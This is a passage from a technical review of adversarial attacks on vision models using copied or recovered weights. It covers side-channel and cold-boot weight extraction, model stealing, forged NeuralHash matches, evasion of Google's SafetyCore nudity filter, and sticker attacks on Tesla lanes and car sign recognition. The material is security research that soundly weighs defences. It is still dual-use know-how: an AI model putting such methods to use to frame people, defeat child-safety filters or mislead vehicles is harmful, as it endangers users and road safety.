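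Noise makes the task much harder. When the noise had a standard deviation of 8, recovering the small classifier took about 400,000 measurements, and at 16, 800,000 were not enough. The team estimated a realistic standard deviation of about 850 by adjusting their simulation until it matched the results of BarraCUDA, a 2025 study that recovered weights from the emissions of a real graphics processor. At that level, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet-B0 classifier from 12.24 million measurements.

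The attack test used only noise-free copies. It shows that an approximate copy can be as useful to an attacker as an exact one, but not that anyone can get such a copy from a real device's power consumption.

### Why wrong weights can give useful gradients

Many of the wrong weights are close to their true values. When rounding makes two neighbouring 16-bit numbers indistinguishable, choosing the wrong one changes the weight by at most about 0.1%.

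The network also removes some of the resulting errors. Rectified linear units remove errors in numbers that stay negative, and rounding removes others. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step and compared the running sums with the originals. After a few additions, more than 80% of the sums were identical again. Convolutions, however, increased the share of wrong values, because each output combines many inputs.

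This explains why the outputs stay close to the original's, but an attack also needs similar gradients. It can still work despite large errors in the copy's weights, as the linear classifier from the first section shows. That classifier's weights were all the same size, and FGSM with a budget of 4/255 lowered its score from 2.0 to −1.14. A copy with the right sign but the wrong size for every weight would produce exactly the same attack.

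Each wrong sign moves one pixel in the wrong direction. If 10% of the signs are wrong, the attack keeps 80% of its effect, and the score still falls to −0.51, so the model gives a wrong answer. The attack fails when more than about 18% of the signs are wrong. With a budget of 8/255, it would still work with up to 34% wrong, so a larger budget can make up for a poorer copy. At 50%, the step does no better than random noise.

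In a deep network, small weight errors should mostly flip the gradient's sign at pixels where the gradient is already close to zero, and those pixels contribute little to the attack. The gradient also depends on which rectified linear units are active, and a close copy should activate nearly the same ones.

Large errors that affect a whole group of weights are more harmful. If all the inputs to a layer are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight that feeds one output barely changes the pattern of power consumption. The copies of the small classifier made with 6,000 and 7,000 measurements had this error in their last layer and consistently got one class wrong. Gradients from such a copy would tend to push images of that class towards the correct answer. Qaiss and colleagues corrected the signs before the attack test, but this correction requires a few labelled images of each class.

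A good copy also reproduces any gradient masking in the original. Its holder would still need the remedies that Athalye and colleagues developed.

### DeepFreeze and the direction of transfer

In *DeepFreeze*, the errors came from real hardware. Won and colleagues recovered classifiers from a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that ran them with an Intel accelerator. They used a cold boot attack, which works because memory loses its contents more slowly when very cold. As with the drone's detector, the model was unencrypted in memory while it ran. The team recovered the architecture every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. Across six small classifiers, accuracy fell by at most 0.5% of its original value.

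The effect of a memory error depends on which bit it changes. Each weight has 32 bits, and 23 of them hold its fine detail, so an error in those bits usually has little effect. An error in one of the eight exponent bits can make the weight enormous. These errors are also the easiest to notice, and the team scaled implausible weights back to a normal size.

The paper measures fidelity using FGSM on LeNet-5, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.01 and 0.1. It reports that 97.66% of the adversarial examples transferred "from M to M'", where M is the original and M' is the recovered copy. An attacker who has only the copy needs transfer in the other direction, because they must make the images on the copy and hope that they work on the original. For a copy this close, the result in that direction is probably similar, but the paper doesn't report it.

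The 97.66% may not be an attack success rate either. The team calls it the average fidelity on adversarial examples, which suggests that it measures how often the two models gave the same answer, including on altered images that fooled neither. Suppose FGSM fools the original on 20 of 100 images and the copy gives the same answer as the original on 98. If both disagreements are among those 20, only 90% of the successful examples transfer.

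The team also considered error rates of up to 1%, which earlier cold boot studies had reported. At these rates, accuracy fell by as much as 70% of its original value. To repair the copies, the team trained them further on the original model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. This brought LeNet-5's accuracy to within about 4% to 6% of the original value, but with weights that differed from the original's. The repaired copy's fidelity on adversarial examples was only 81.78% at a budget of 0.01 and 89.20% at 0.1.

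### Classifiers copied through their answers

An attacker can also train a copy entirely on the original model's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. *ES Attack* (2020) ran PGD on such copies and submitted the resulting images to the original. These attacks succeeded about as often as white-box attacks on the original, and in most cases more than 90% of the time.

Other copies did worse. Wang et al. (2021), in *Black-Box Dissector*, copied a ResNet-34 classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures using several methods and architectures. They then ran PGD on the copies with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the success rates against the original for the earlier methods they tested:

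| Architecture of the copy | KnockoffNets | ActiveThief (k-Center) | ActiveThief (Entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 57.85% | 57.44% | 63.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.33% | 57.90% | 66.76% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.04% | 57.01% | 58.19% |
| VGG-16 | 42.88% | 16.49% | 55.43% |
| DenseNet | 60.77% | 60.72% | 62.05% |

ResNet-18 beat ResNet-34 with all three methods, even though the original was a ResNet-34. The choice of method mattered a great deal for VGG-16 and little for DenseNet. Wang et al. argue that attacks succeed more often when the copy is more similar to the original, and report that their method raised success rates by 4.91 to 16.20 percentage points.

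The difference between *ES Attack* and *Black-Box Dissector* doesn't show which copying method is better. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, warns that papers on black-box attacks and papers on copying models have different purposes and tests. A copy can be useful for generating adversarial examples even if it isn't a good replacement for the original.

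### Copying a detector through its answers

Detectors reveal less about themselves than classifiers do. They usually return nothing for unfamiliar images, and non-maximum suppression hides most of the boxes they calculate. According to Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, only Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitated Detectors*, had tried to copy one before. (The MEAOD team is not the one behind NeuroDeX.)

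MEAOD collects images of the right kind, submits those that its unfinished copy is least certain about, and trains the copy on the returned boxes. It then adds pictures from the internet for classes that rarely appear. With 10,000 queries, the copies reached between 65% and 85% of the original's mAP50. These are the results on nuImages, a collection of street scenes, for copies that all used the YOLOv5 architecture:

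| Original | Original's mAP50 | Copy's mAP50 | Copy as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.579 | 80.5% |
| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | 0.576 | 72.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.742 | 0.552 | 74.4% |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.615 | 0.523 | 85.0% |

The least accurate copy has the highest share of its original's mAP50 because that original, Fast R-CNN, was also the least accurate. The copies' scores vary less than the originals', which suggests that the training images and the YOLOv5 architecture determined much of the result. A copy of YOLOv5 trained on randomly chosen images still reached 70.2% of the original's mAP50. The main experiments do not include a detector trained on the same images with their public labels, which would show how much the original's answers contributed.

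These scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity. MEAOD discards doubtful boxes and adds objects that the original seems to have missed. This makes the copy a better detector but may make it less faithful, and an attacker benefits from a copy that shares the original's mistakes. Li and colleagues say that their copies don't learn enough about the original's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. They conclude that watermarks, which let a model's owner recognise copies, would not work against MEAOD.

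Koda and Morikawa (2024), in *Bounding-box Watermarking*, found that copied detectors can pick up small peculiarities of the original. They had a YOLOv8s detector return slightly enlarged boxes for objects with certain features, and trained smaller YOLOv8n detectors on its outputs. In one test, enlarging the boxes of 2% of objects by 5% was enough to identify every copy. But a deliberate error that appears many times in the training data is probably easier to learn than the exact position of a decision boundary.

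An owner may also be able to stop the copying early. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to MEAOD, presents a method for detecting users whose images cover an unusually wide range of features. When the method detected the simulated attackers, their copies had reached only about 7% to 14% of the original's mAP50. An attacker with several accounts might avoid detection.

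None of these three studies tested whether adversarial examples made on a copied detector also fool the original. The closest evidence comes from surrogates that were not trained on the target's outputs, and the results vary widely. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), one version of YOLOv3 lost 43.38% of its mAP to an attack that used its own weights, but only 4.41% on average to attacks made on other detectors. Attacks did not always transfer well between detectors that shared a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

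*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined several surrogates and used the target's outputs to adjust their weights. With two surrogates and no adjustment, the attack made objects vanish from RetinaNet's output 27% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised this to 81%, using an average of 8.5 queries per image. With five surrogates, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against three detectors and took about two queries per image. At that rate, the 10,000 queries that MEAOD uses to make a copy would be enough to attack about 5,000 images directly. A copy is more useful to an attacker who can't query the target during the attack, for instance because it runs in someone else's car.

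## Image scanners on phones

Google and Apple have both put image-scanning networks on phones, and researchers have recovered copies of both. Google's SafetyCore scans for nudity so that an app can warn the user. Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise known images of child sexual abuse, and a match could have led to a report to the authorities. Both copies behaved almost exactly like the originals, so the danger of an attack depended more on what the product did with a wrong result than on how closely the copy matched the original.

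### SafetyCore and three blurred pictures

SafetyCore is an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity and to ask users whether they want to see them. According to Google, these warnings are on by default for teenagers and off for adults, and the phone does not send the pictures or the results to Google.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the French company Skyld AI, report finding the model in an unencrypted TFLite file on a Pixel 6 phone. The model takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores. Explicit pictures raised some of the scores above 0.5, while harmless ones did not. The team used REOM to convert the model into a form that computes gradients, and saw no significant difference between the converted model and the original.

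They then used PGD to alter three harmless pictures until the original model classed them as explicit. When they sent the pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three, so the perturbations still worked after the pictures were sent through the app. However, the pictures were already the size the model expects, and the team had avoided lossy compression, which would have removed part of the perturbation.

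Guyomard and colleagues produced three false alarms but don't report how many pictures they tried, so the attack's success rate is unknown. For ethical reasons, they also don't show the opposite attack, in which an explicit picture escapes the blur. They say that the method is the same in both directions, which is plausible, but three false alarms are not enough to support their claim that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture.

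Google does not seem to have responded publicly to the paper. Its help page says the feature may miss nudity or flag harmless pictures, but doesn't mention deliberate attacks. An earlier statement from February 2025, in The Hacker News' *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification* (2025), addresses a different concern, that SafetyCore might be scanning people's phones without their consent.

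### Altering the image or the model

The abstract of *Breaking SafetyCore* says that an adversary can extract and manipulate the model, but the team manipulated only images. Someone who controls a phone could tamper with the model itself without using gradients, for instance by replacing it with one that never finds anything. Tampering affects only the phones that the attacker controls, whereas an adversarial example requires no control over the recipient's phone and can work on every phone that runs the same model.

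A stranger who wants to send a nude picture to a teenager without triggering a warning would therefore need an adversarial example. Adults who dislike the warnings can turn them off. Guyomard and colleagues add that adversarial examples may stop working when Google updates the model, although anyone who recovers the new version can make new ones.

False alarms do little harm in a product of this kind, as Apple (2021) argued about a similar warning for children in its Messages app. A child who opens a wrongly flagged picture sees something harmless. If the child is under 13 and the phone notifies the parents, they can look at the picture themselves. Apple's discussion of errors in this feature covers only false alarms, but a missed picture is more serious because the child sees it without warning.

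### How NeuralHash compares pictures

NeuralHash reduces each picture to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It does not classify what the picture shows. Under the plan Apple announced in August 2021, a phone would compute the fingerprint of every photo being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images.

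A network with 1.8 million parameters first turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers, z. A fixed table of coefficients, B, then combines these into 96 weighted sums, y = Bz. Each sum gives one bit of the fingerprint, which is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. Each bit therefore records which side of a flat boundary in 128-dimensional space the picture is on. An attacker has to push the picture across only one boundary to change the fingerprint, but has to get it onto the right side of all 96 to match a chosen fingerprint.

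The network was on people's devices before the scanning was due to begin. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021) reports that the network was in iOS 14.3. In August 2021 a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working version, and within hours someone had produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) reports that within 48 hours anonymous users had made several pictures that matched the fingerprint of an existing target.

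In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues recovered the network from a Mac and rebuilt it in PyTorch. On 100,000 pictures, their version differed from a separately extracted copy by only one bit of one fingerprint. This shows only that the two copies agreed. Ygvar warned, in a note quoted in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, that rounding errors make different Apple devices produce slightly different fingerprints. A forged picture that matches exactly on a computer might therefore be a few bits off on a phone.

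### Forced matches and changed fingerprints

For their main experiments, Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 photographs of dogs in place of the real list and attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried to alter each ImageNet photograph so that its fingerprint matched a dog photograph's. Separately, they tried to change each fingerprint by altering the whole picture, only its edges, or as few pixels as possible.

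| Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ2 distance | Average largest change to a pixel value | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a match | 90.81% | 20.8 | 0.312 | 1,190 |
| Change the fingerprint, whole picture | 100% | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 5 |
| Change the fingerprint, edges only | 99.95% | 1.39 | 0.084 | 150 |
| Change the fingerprint, few pixels | 98.21% | 2.91 | 0.830 | 3,095 |

Forcing a match required an ℓ2 distance about 29 times as large as the easiest method of changing a fingerprint, and more than 200 times as many steps. The paper doesn't say whether it measures distances on the network's pixel scale, from −1 to 1, or the usual scale, from 0 to 1. On either scale, the largest change to any pixel value in a forced match averaged at least 40/255, five times the common budget of 8/255. Most of these pictures had patches of colour that were sometimes conspicuous. When the team changed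 fingerprints by altering the whole picture, the largest change averaged about 1/255 or less.

The team helped the attack reach its 90.81% success rate by choosing, for each photograph, the dog fingerprint that was already closest. If every bit were set by a coin toss, two fingerprints would differ in 48 bits on average, but the closest of 20,580 would differ in only about 29. An attacker who knew only a few real fingerprints would have to start further away and might succeed less often.

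The success rates for changed fingerprints use a very loose definition, since changing one bit out of 96 counts as a success. That would have been enough against Apple's system, which required exact matches, according to Educated Guesswork. The whole-picture attack also succeeded every time with stricter targets, even when more than half of the bits had to change, and the altered pictures remained similar to the originals.

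A scanner could accept near matches instead, but it would flag more innocent pictures. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) tested this trade-off for perceptual hashing in general. Its black-box attack kept more than 99.9% of images from matching while preserving their content. A tolerance wide enough to make the attack harder would probably flag over a billion images wrongly every day.

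Recovering the weights adds little for someone who only wants to avoid a match. In Struppek and colleagues' NeuralHash study, ordinary image edits that need no access to the network changed between about 1% and 37% of the hash's 96 bits, depending on the edit. Even moderate compression changed about 2%, or two bits on average, which could break an exact match without any attack. Gradients probably matter much more for forcing a match, because a random edit has almost no chance of producing 96 chosen bits. The study included no attempts to force a match without gradients, so its results don't measure the difference.

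### Thirty matches by accident or on purpose

Altering an image to change its fingerprint lets an offender escape detection, which leaves everyone else no worse off than without the scanner. But an image altered to force a match can cause the scanner to flag an innocent person. Struppek and colleagues describe an attacker who sends altered pictures to a victim, and a government that spreads altered protest photographs to identify the people who save them.

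To frame someone under Apple's plan, an attacker would have needed the network, at least one fingerprint from the secret list, and a way to get the pictures into the victim's iCloud Photos. Encryption made the list hard to read, but as Educated Guesswork points out, anyone who knows that a particular illegal picture is on the list can compute its fingerprint with the recovered network.

Apple's first safeguard was a threshold. Its servers could not read any match until an account had about 30 of them. Apple had compared 100 million innocent photographs with the real list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag any given account with a probability below one in a trillion. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 would achieve this even for a library of nearly six million photos. (A burst of almost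 identical photos would not produce independent errors.)

The calculation covers only accidental matches. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls the procedure reasonable for ordinary errors but useless against an attacker who forges matches. At the success rate from the dog experiment, forging 30 pictures would take about 33 attempts, and the attacker could check each one on the recovered copy of the model before sending it. The threshold also doesn't help detect pictures the scanner misses, and an offender with only a few known images would never reach it.

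### What a second check can repair

After the first forged match appeared, Apple told the news site Motherboard that the published network was a generic version rather than the final one, and that it had never intended to keep the algorithm secret. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* reports this reply and two further checks that Apple described. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would compute a second, secret fingerprint from a small version of each matching photo. If that also matched, human reviewers would look at the small versions before Apple disabled the account or reported anyone.

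An attacker can't compute gradients through a network they have never seen, so a forged picture would have to fool the second fingerprint by transfer. It would also have to match one particular entry on the list, and targeted attacks transferred poorly in the REOM study. A second fingerprint would therefore probably reject most forgeries, although nobody outside Apple could test the one Apple had planned.

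Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow tried a rough version of the idea by giving the first pair of colliding pictures to CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates images to text. CLIP could tell them apart. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since he tested only one pair and its creator had not tried to fool CLIP.

A second fingerprint must also fail on different pictures from the first. The blog Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second fingerprint that scrambles the output of the first. The two would look unrelated, but any two pictures that shared the first fingerprint would also share the second. The blog suggests that Apple's second network may have resembled NeuralHash, and recommends that Apple publish statistics on how often the two made the same mistakes. If the second fingerprint leaked, Apple could replace it on its servers without updating any phones.

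Apple's servers would have run the second check only on photos whose first fingerprint matched the list, so it could not have caught photos altered so that they no longer matched. The second check also would not have helped if someone had slipped an innocent picture into the list, because both fingerprints would match. Apple tried to prevent this by accepting only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and relied on its reviewers to notice any innocent pictures that got through.

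Reviewers are a strong safeguard against false reports, but an attacker can waste their time. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Motherboard that forged matches could do little more than annoy Apple's staff until the staff found a way to filter them out. Educated Guesswork, however, warned that human review would not work well if the number of cases became very large.

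A server check also takes away some privacy, because the company must be able to see some version of the pictures. Apple's design let the company see only small versions of matching photos from accounts above the threshold. SafetyCore has no server check. Google could add a second model to the phone, but an attacker could recover both models and craft a picture that fools both.

### Why the scanner can't stay secret

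Like the drone's detector, a phone's scanner has to be in memory in usable form while it runs, so encryption only makes the network harder to copy. Even an attacker who can't extract the network can test pictures on their own phone if it shows the results. *Bugs in our Pockets* gives this as one reason scanners on users' devices are easier to attack than those on servers. Apple's design hid whether a photo matched the list, but anyone with the recovered network could compute a photo's fingerprint.

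Apple also had a reason not to hide NeuralHash. It wanted outside researchers to confirm that phones compared photos only with the list of abuse images, which they could do only by inspecting the code. It also promised to give every user the same network and list, so that no government could have it target particular people. These promises protect users from misuse by Apple or a government, but they also mean that an attacker can use one recovered copy of the network to prepare attacks against any user's phone.

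A future scanner could be harder to fool without being kept secret. Struppek and colleagues thought training on adversarial examples might help, but doubted that it would ever make such networks fully robust. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which proposes its own hashing system, claims that this kind of training alone makes both attacks extremely difficult, even for an attacker who has the weights. Apple's phones never ran a hardened version of NeuralHash that could have settled the question.

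### The end of Apple's plan

Apple paused its scanning plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout*. The scanning never began, so no forged NeuralHash match led to a false accusation.

The attacks may have contributed to the decision, but Apple did not name them as a reason. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other kinds of content. Apple also mentioned innocent people on other platforms who had got into trouble over ordinary pictures of their babies. It instead expanded its nudity warnings, which work on the phone and don't give the company access to the pictures.

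In 2024, two women sued Apple for failing to look for child abuse images on iCloud, where people had shared images of the women's childhood abuse. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in July 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. The judge ruled that US law shields Apple from liability for what its users store and doesn't require it to search for abuse images. The women's lawyer said they were considering an appeal, and West Virginia's attorney-general has brought a similar case.

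## Cars and road signs

The researchers who attacked SafetyCore sent picture files to the phone, so they controlled nearly every pixel value that reached the model. A car's camera takes its own pictures, and an attacker outside the car can put a sticker on a sign, tape on the road or a screen at the roadside, but the light, the lens and the car's movement also affect the pixel values. Recovered weights may still help the attacker design the sticker. Whether the sticker affects the car also depends on how the rest of the software uses the network's output.

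### Tesla's wipers and lanes

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes tests on a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The researchers had gained full control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

They found that the automatic wipers relied on a camera instead of a rain sensor. A wide-angle camera filmed the windscreen, and a neural network gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to show moisture. A much larger network detected the lane markings and most other things Autopilot needed to detect. Its results went into a map of the car's surroundings, which the software used to steer. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither the wipers nor lane detection used them.

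The team controlled the computer but still had to treat the network as a black box, because Tesla had converted its calculations to 8-bit whole numbers and compiled some layers from its own private code. They could feed it a picture and read the score, but each attempt took at least a second. At that speed, estimating the gradient of one 1280 by 960 picture by changing one pixel at a time would take two weeks. The team tried methods that estimate gradients or train a surrogate, and found them too slow. BTD and REOM came out years later, and neither handles code compiled for a graphics processor, as Tesla's was.

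The team used particle swarm optimisation instead, a search that needs no gradients. It started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. The search raised the rain score of one picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204, well above the example threshold of 0.25, with changes that people could hardly see. When the team fed the picture to the car's computer, the wipers started at high speed.

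They could not reproduce this noise in front of the camera. Limiting the noise to a patch still gave a high enough rain score on the computer, but the patch's shape and brightness were hard to control in the real world. They then put a screen in front of the car and used its rain score to choose what to display. Random dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A computer-generated texture that can look like water or stone had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. The texture was plainly visible, and it may have worked partly because it resembled drops of water.

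The lane attacks also worked better on the computer than on the road. Strong digital noise on a lane line removed the line from the network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On the road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but the team thought a driver would notice the patches. They concluded that lane detection was robust against inconspicuous markings of this kind.

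Adding a false lane was easier. The team painted three small squares into a camera picture, and the network detected a lane there with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, on Autopilot, followed them into the oncoming lane. The team doesn't describe using optimisation to design the squares or the stickers, so their most dangerous visual attack seems to have needed neither weights nor gradients, although reading the network's output made it easier to test ideas. They also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, which required control of its computer but no adversarial example.

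Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with a summary of the research. Tesla said that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that a driver could override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla had fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering attack in updates from 2017 and 2018, before it received the report. In its replies, Tesla mentioned no change to the wiper or lane networks. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the work. Tesla's answer about the lanes depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to an unsupervised self-driving car.

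### What changes between the sticker and the network

Printing is the first obstacle to a pixel-level attack. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested this by printing adversarial images, photographing them with a phone and giving the cropped photos to a classifier. It measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that no longer fool the classifier after being printed and photographed. Some images still fooled it, but the conditions were mild, with normal indoor light and the camera pointing almost straight at the page.

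*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations with budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, and the classifier recognised the photographed images correctly. Printers do not reproduce every colour exactly, and their errors can easily be larger than these perturbations.

A sign detail that covers three by three pixels at 10 metres covers only one pixel at 30 metres, so a pattern calculated for one distance may blur away at another. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) found that changes in distance severely disrupted most attacks. Viewing the sign from an angle also squeezes the pattern in one direction, while sun and shade change its brightness and colours.

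The camera's software then alters the picture before the network receives it. The Tesla's camera recorded a wider range of brightness than an 8-bit image can hold, and the software compressed this range. The wide-angle lens also made the screen in the wiper test look much smaller. As with phone apps, an attacker who has only the weights still needs the image-handling code or a similar camera.

### Designing one pattern for many views

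Attackers can make up for some of these losses by including them in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called Expectation Over Transformation. (Athalye also led the study of masked gradients.) Instead of altering an image so that it fools the classifier once, the method looks for an altered image x' that works on average over many random changes of view. It maximises

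E[log P(y* | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x))]

where E is the average over random transformations t, such as rotation, a change of distance or a change in brightness. P(y* | t(x')) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class y* chosen by the attacker. The second term keeps the change small, with d as the visible difference from the original x and λ as the weight given to that difference.

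The team tested the method on Inception v3, first with simulated views and then with two 3D-printed objects, each photographed 100 times from different viewpoints:

| Test | Share of views classified as the attacker's chosen class |
|---|---|
| 1,000 altered pictures, simulated views | 96.4% |
| 200 altered 3D models, simulated views | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, to be classified as a rifle | 82% |
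| Printed baseball, to be classified as an espresso | 59% |

The classifier recognised the turtle in only 2% of the photographs and the baseball in 10%. However, an attack that must work across a wider range of views usually needs a larger perturbation, so a sticker that works along a whole stretch of road is likely to be easy to see.

The method relies on gradients because it tests many views at each step. The 3D tests averaged the loss over 40 views at a time, which takes 40 forward and backward passes for an attacker who has the weights. Without the weights, estimating the same gradient by changing one value at a time in a 224 by 224 colour image would take about six million queries per step, or 70 days at the speed of the Tesla tests. Searching over a few properties of a texture takes far fewer queries, and Tencent Keen Security Lab did something close to this with its screen. An attacker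 can also calculate the pattern on a surrogate model, but it then has to work both through a camera and on a different model.

A real printer and camera have no formula to differentiate. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* therefore skips the printing and photographing on the backward pass, as attacks do against defences that clean up an image. The loss is still calculated from the printed and photographed image. This restored the effect of FGSM and PGD and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero in many cases. The test was small, with 113 photographs taken by hand, and the attacks worked poorly on the digital files. Because they were fitted to one printing and photographing process, they might also do worse with another printer or camera.

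### Traffic signs in production cars

Methods like these made road signs a popular target. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes sticker attacks that fooled a research sign classifier in drive-by tests, contrary to an earlier claim that a moving car would be safe. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, made with black-box access, consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car on the road.

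In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; not the Daedalus team) borrowed or rented four of these five models for testing: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which model they left out or which results belong to which car.

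The team reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign: RP2, SIB and FTE. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they made each sticker using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove towards the signs on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination, and counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign when it should have.

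| Car | Sign | Sticker designs that worked | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average transfer success rate in the original papers was 51.6%. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed every time in these tests.

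The two averages measure different things because the original papers mostly counted the video frames in which a research model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past it. A sticker that hides a sign in half of the frames can therefore have a published success rate of 50% and still never stop a car from displaying the sign.

### How a car's memory defeats a hiding attack

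Ordinary tracking software keeps a detected object for up to about three seconds, so an attack that works in only a few frames may have no effect. Three of the four cars, C2, C3 and C4, kept signs in memory for much longer. The team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position.

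To hide a sign from a car that memorises the signs it detects, a sticker must work every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and each attack has a 50% chance of working on each one. The hiding attack then succeeds in about 3% of drives and the false-sign attack in about 97%.

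Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how much this memory would weaken white-box attacks. They printed the three hiding attacks and measured how often each worked in every five-metre stretch up to 30 metres from the sign. They then calculated the chance of hiding the sign throughout an approach at 25 to 35 mph:

| Attack | White-box, average over distances | Worst five-metre stretch | White-box, with memory | Transfer to six other models, with memory |
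|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

FTE's success rate is higher with memory than in its worst stretch because a car may travel more than five metres before it memorises a sign. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but mostly failed between 5 and 15 metres, which gave the car time to detect it.

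With memory included, RP2 and FTE did worse on the models they were made for than on other models. The transfer results are averages over six models, and a few easily fooled models can raise an average, so this doesn't mean that having the weights is a disadvantage. But an attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car gains little from the weights if the sticker fails along one stretch of road. Someone with the weights could concentrate on the distances where the sticker fails, but the three attacks predate the discovery of this memory, so their designers had no reason to do that.

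These estimates may be too low. The calculation treats successive chances to detect a sign as independent, and assumes that a car may need as little as a twentieth of a second to memorise the sign. At 30 mph, the car would then have about 45 separate chances in the last 30 metres. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next.

Memory also can't explain all the failures in the real cars. C1 did not keep stop signs in memory, yet all six stickers failed against it. The only two successes were against C2, which did keep them in memory. The cars' networks may have been too different from the surrogates. The team offers possible reasons for C2's weakness, such as an older model design or an effort to reduce false alarms, but could not test them without access to the software.

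The car park's 5 mph speed limit probably made hiding a sign harder, because the sticker had to keep working for much longer. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. All tests took place on sunny afternoons, in a narrow range of brightness. The results are therefore good evidence that published success rates don't apply to cars in general, but they don't measure the risk on an ordinary road.

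False signs may be the greater danger. SIB also has a version that makes a stop sign appear where there is none. With memory included, its estimated success rate was 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% on other models. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

### When the whole car has to fail

A car that misses a sign or an obstacle may still drive safely, because other parts of its software track objects, plan a route and control the speed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system.

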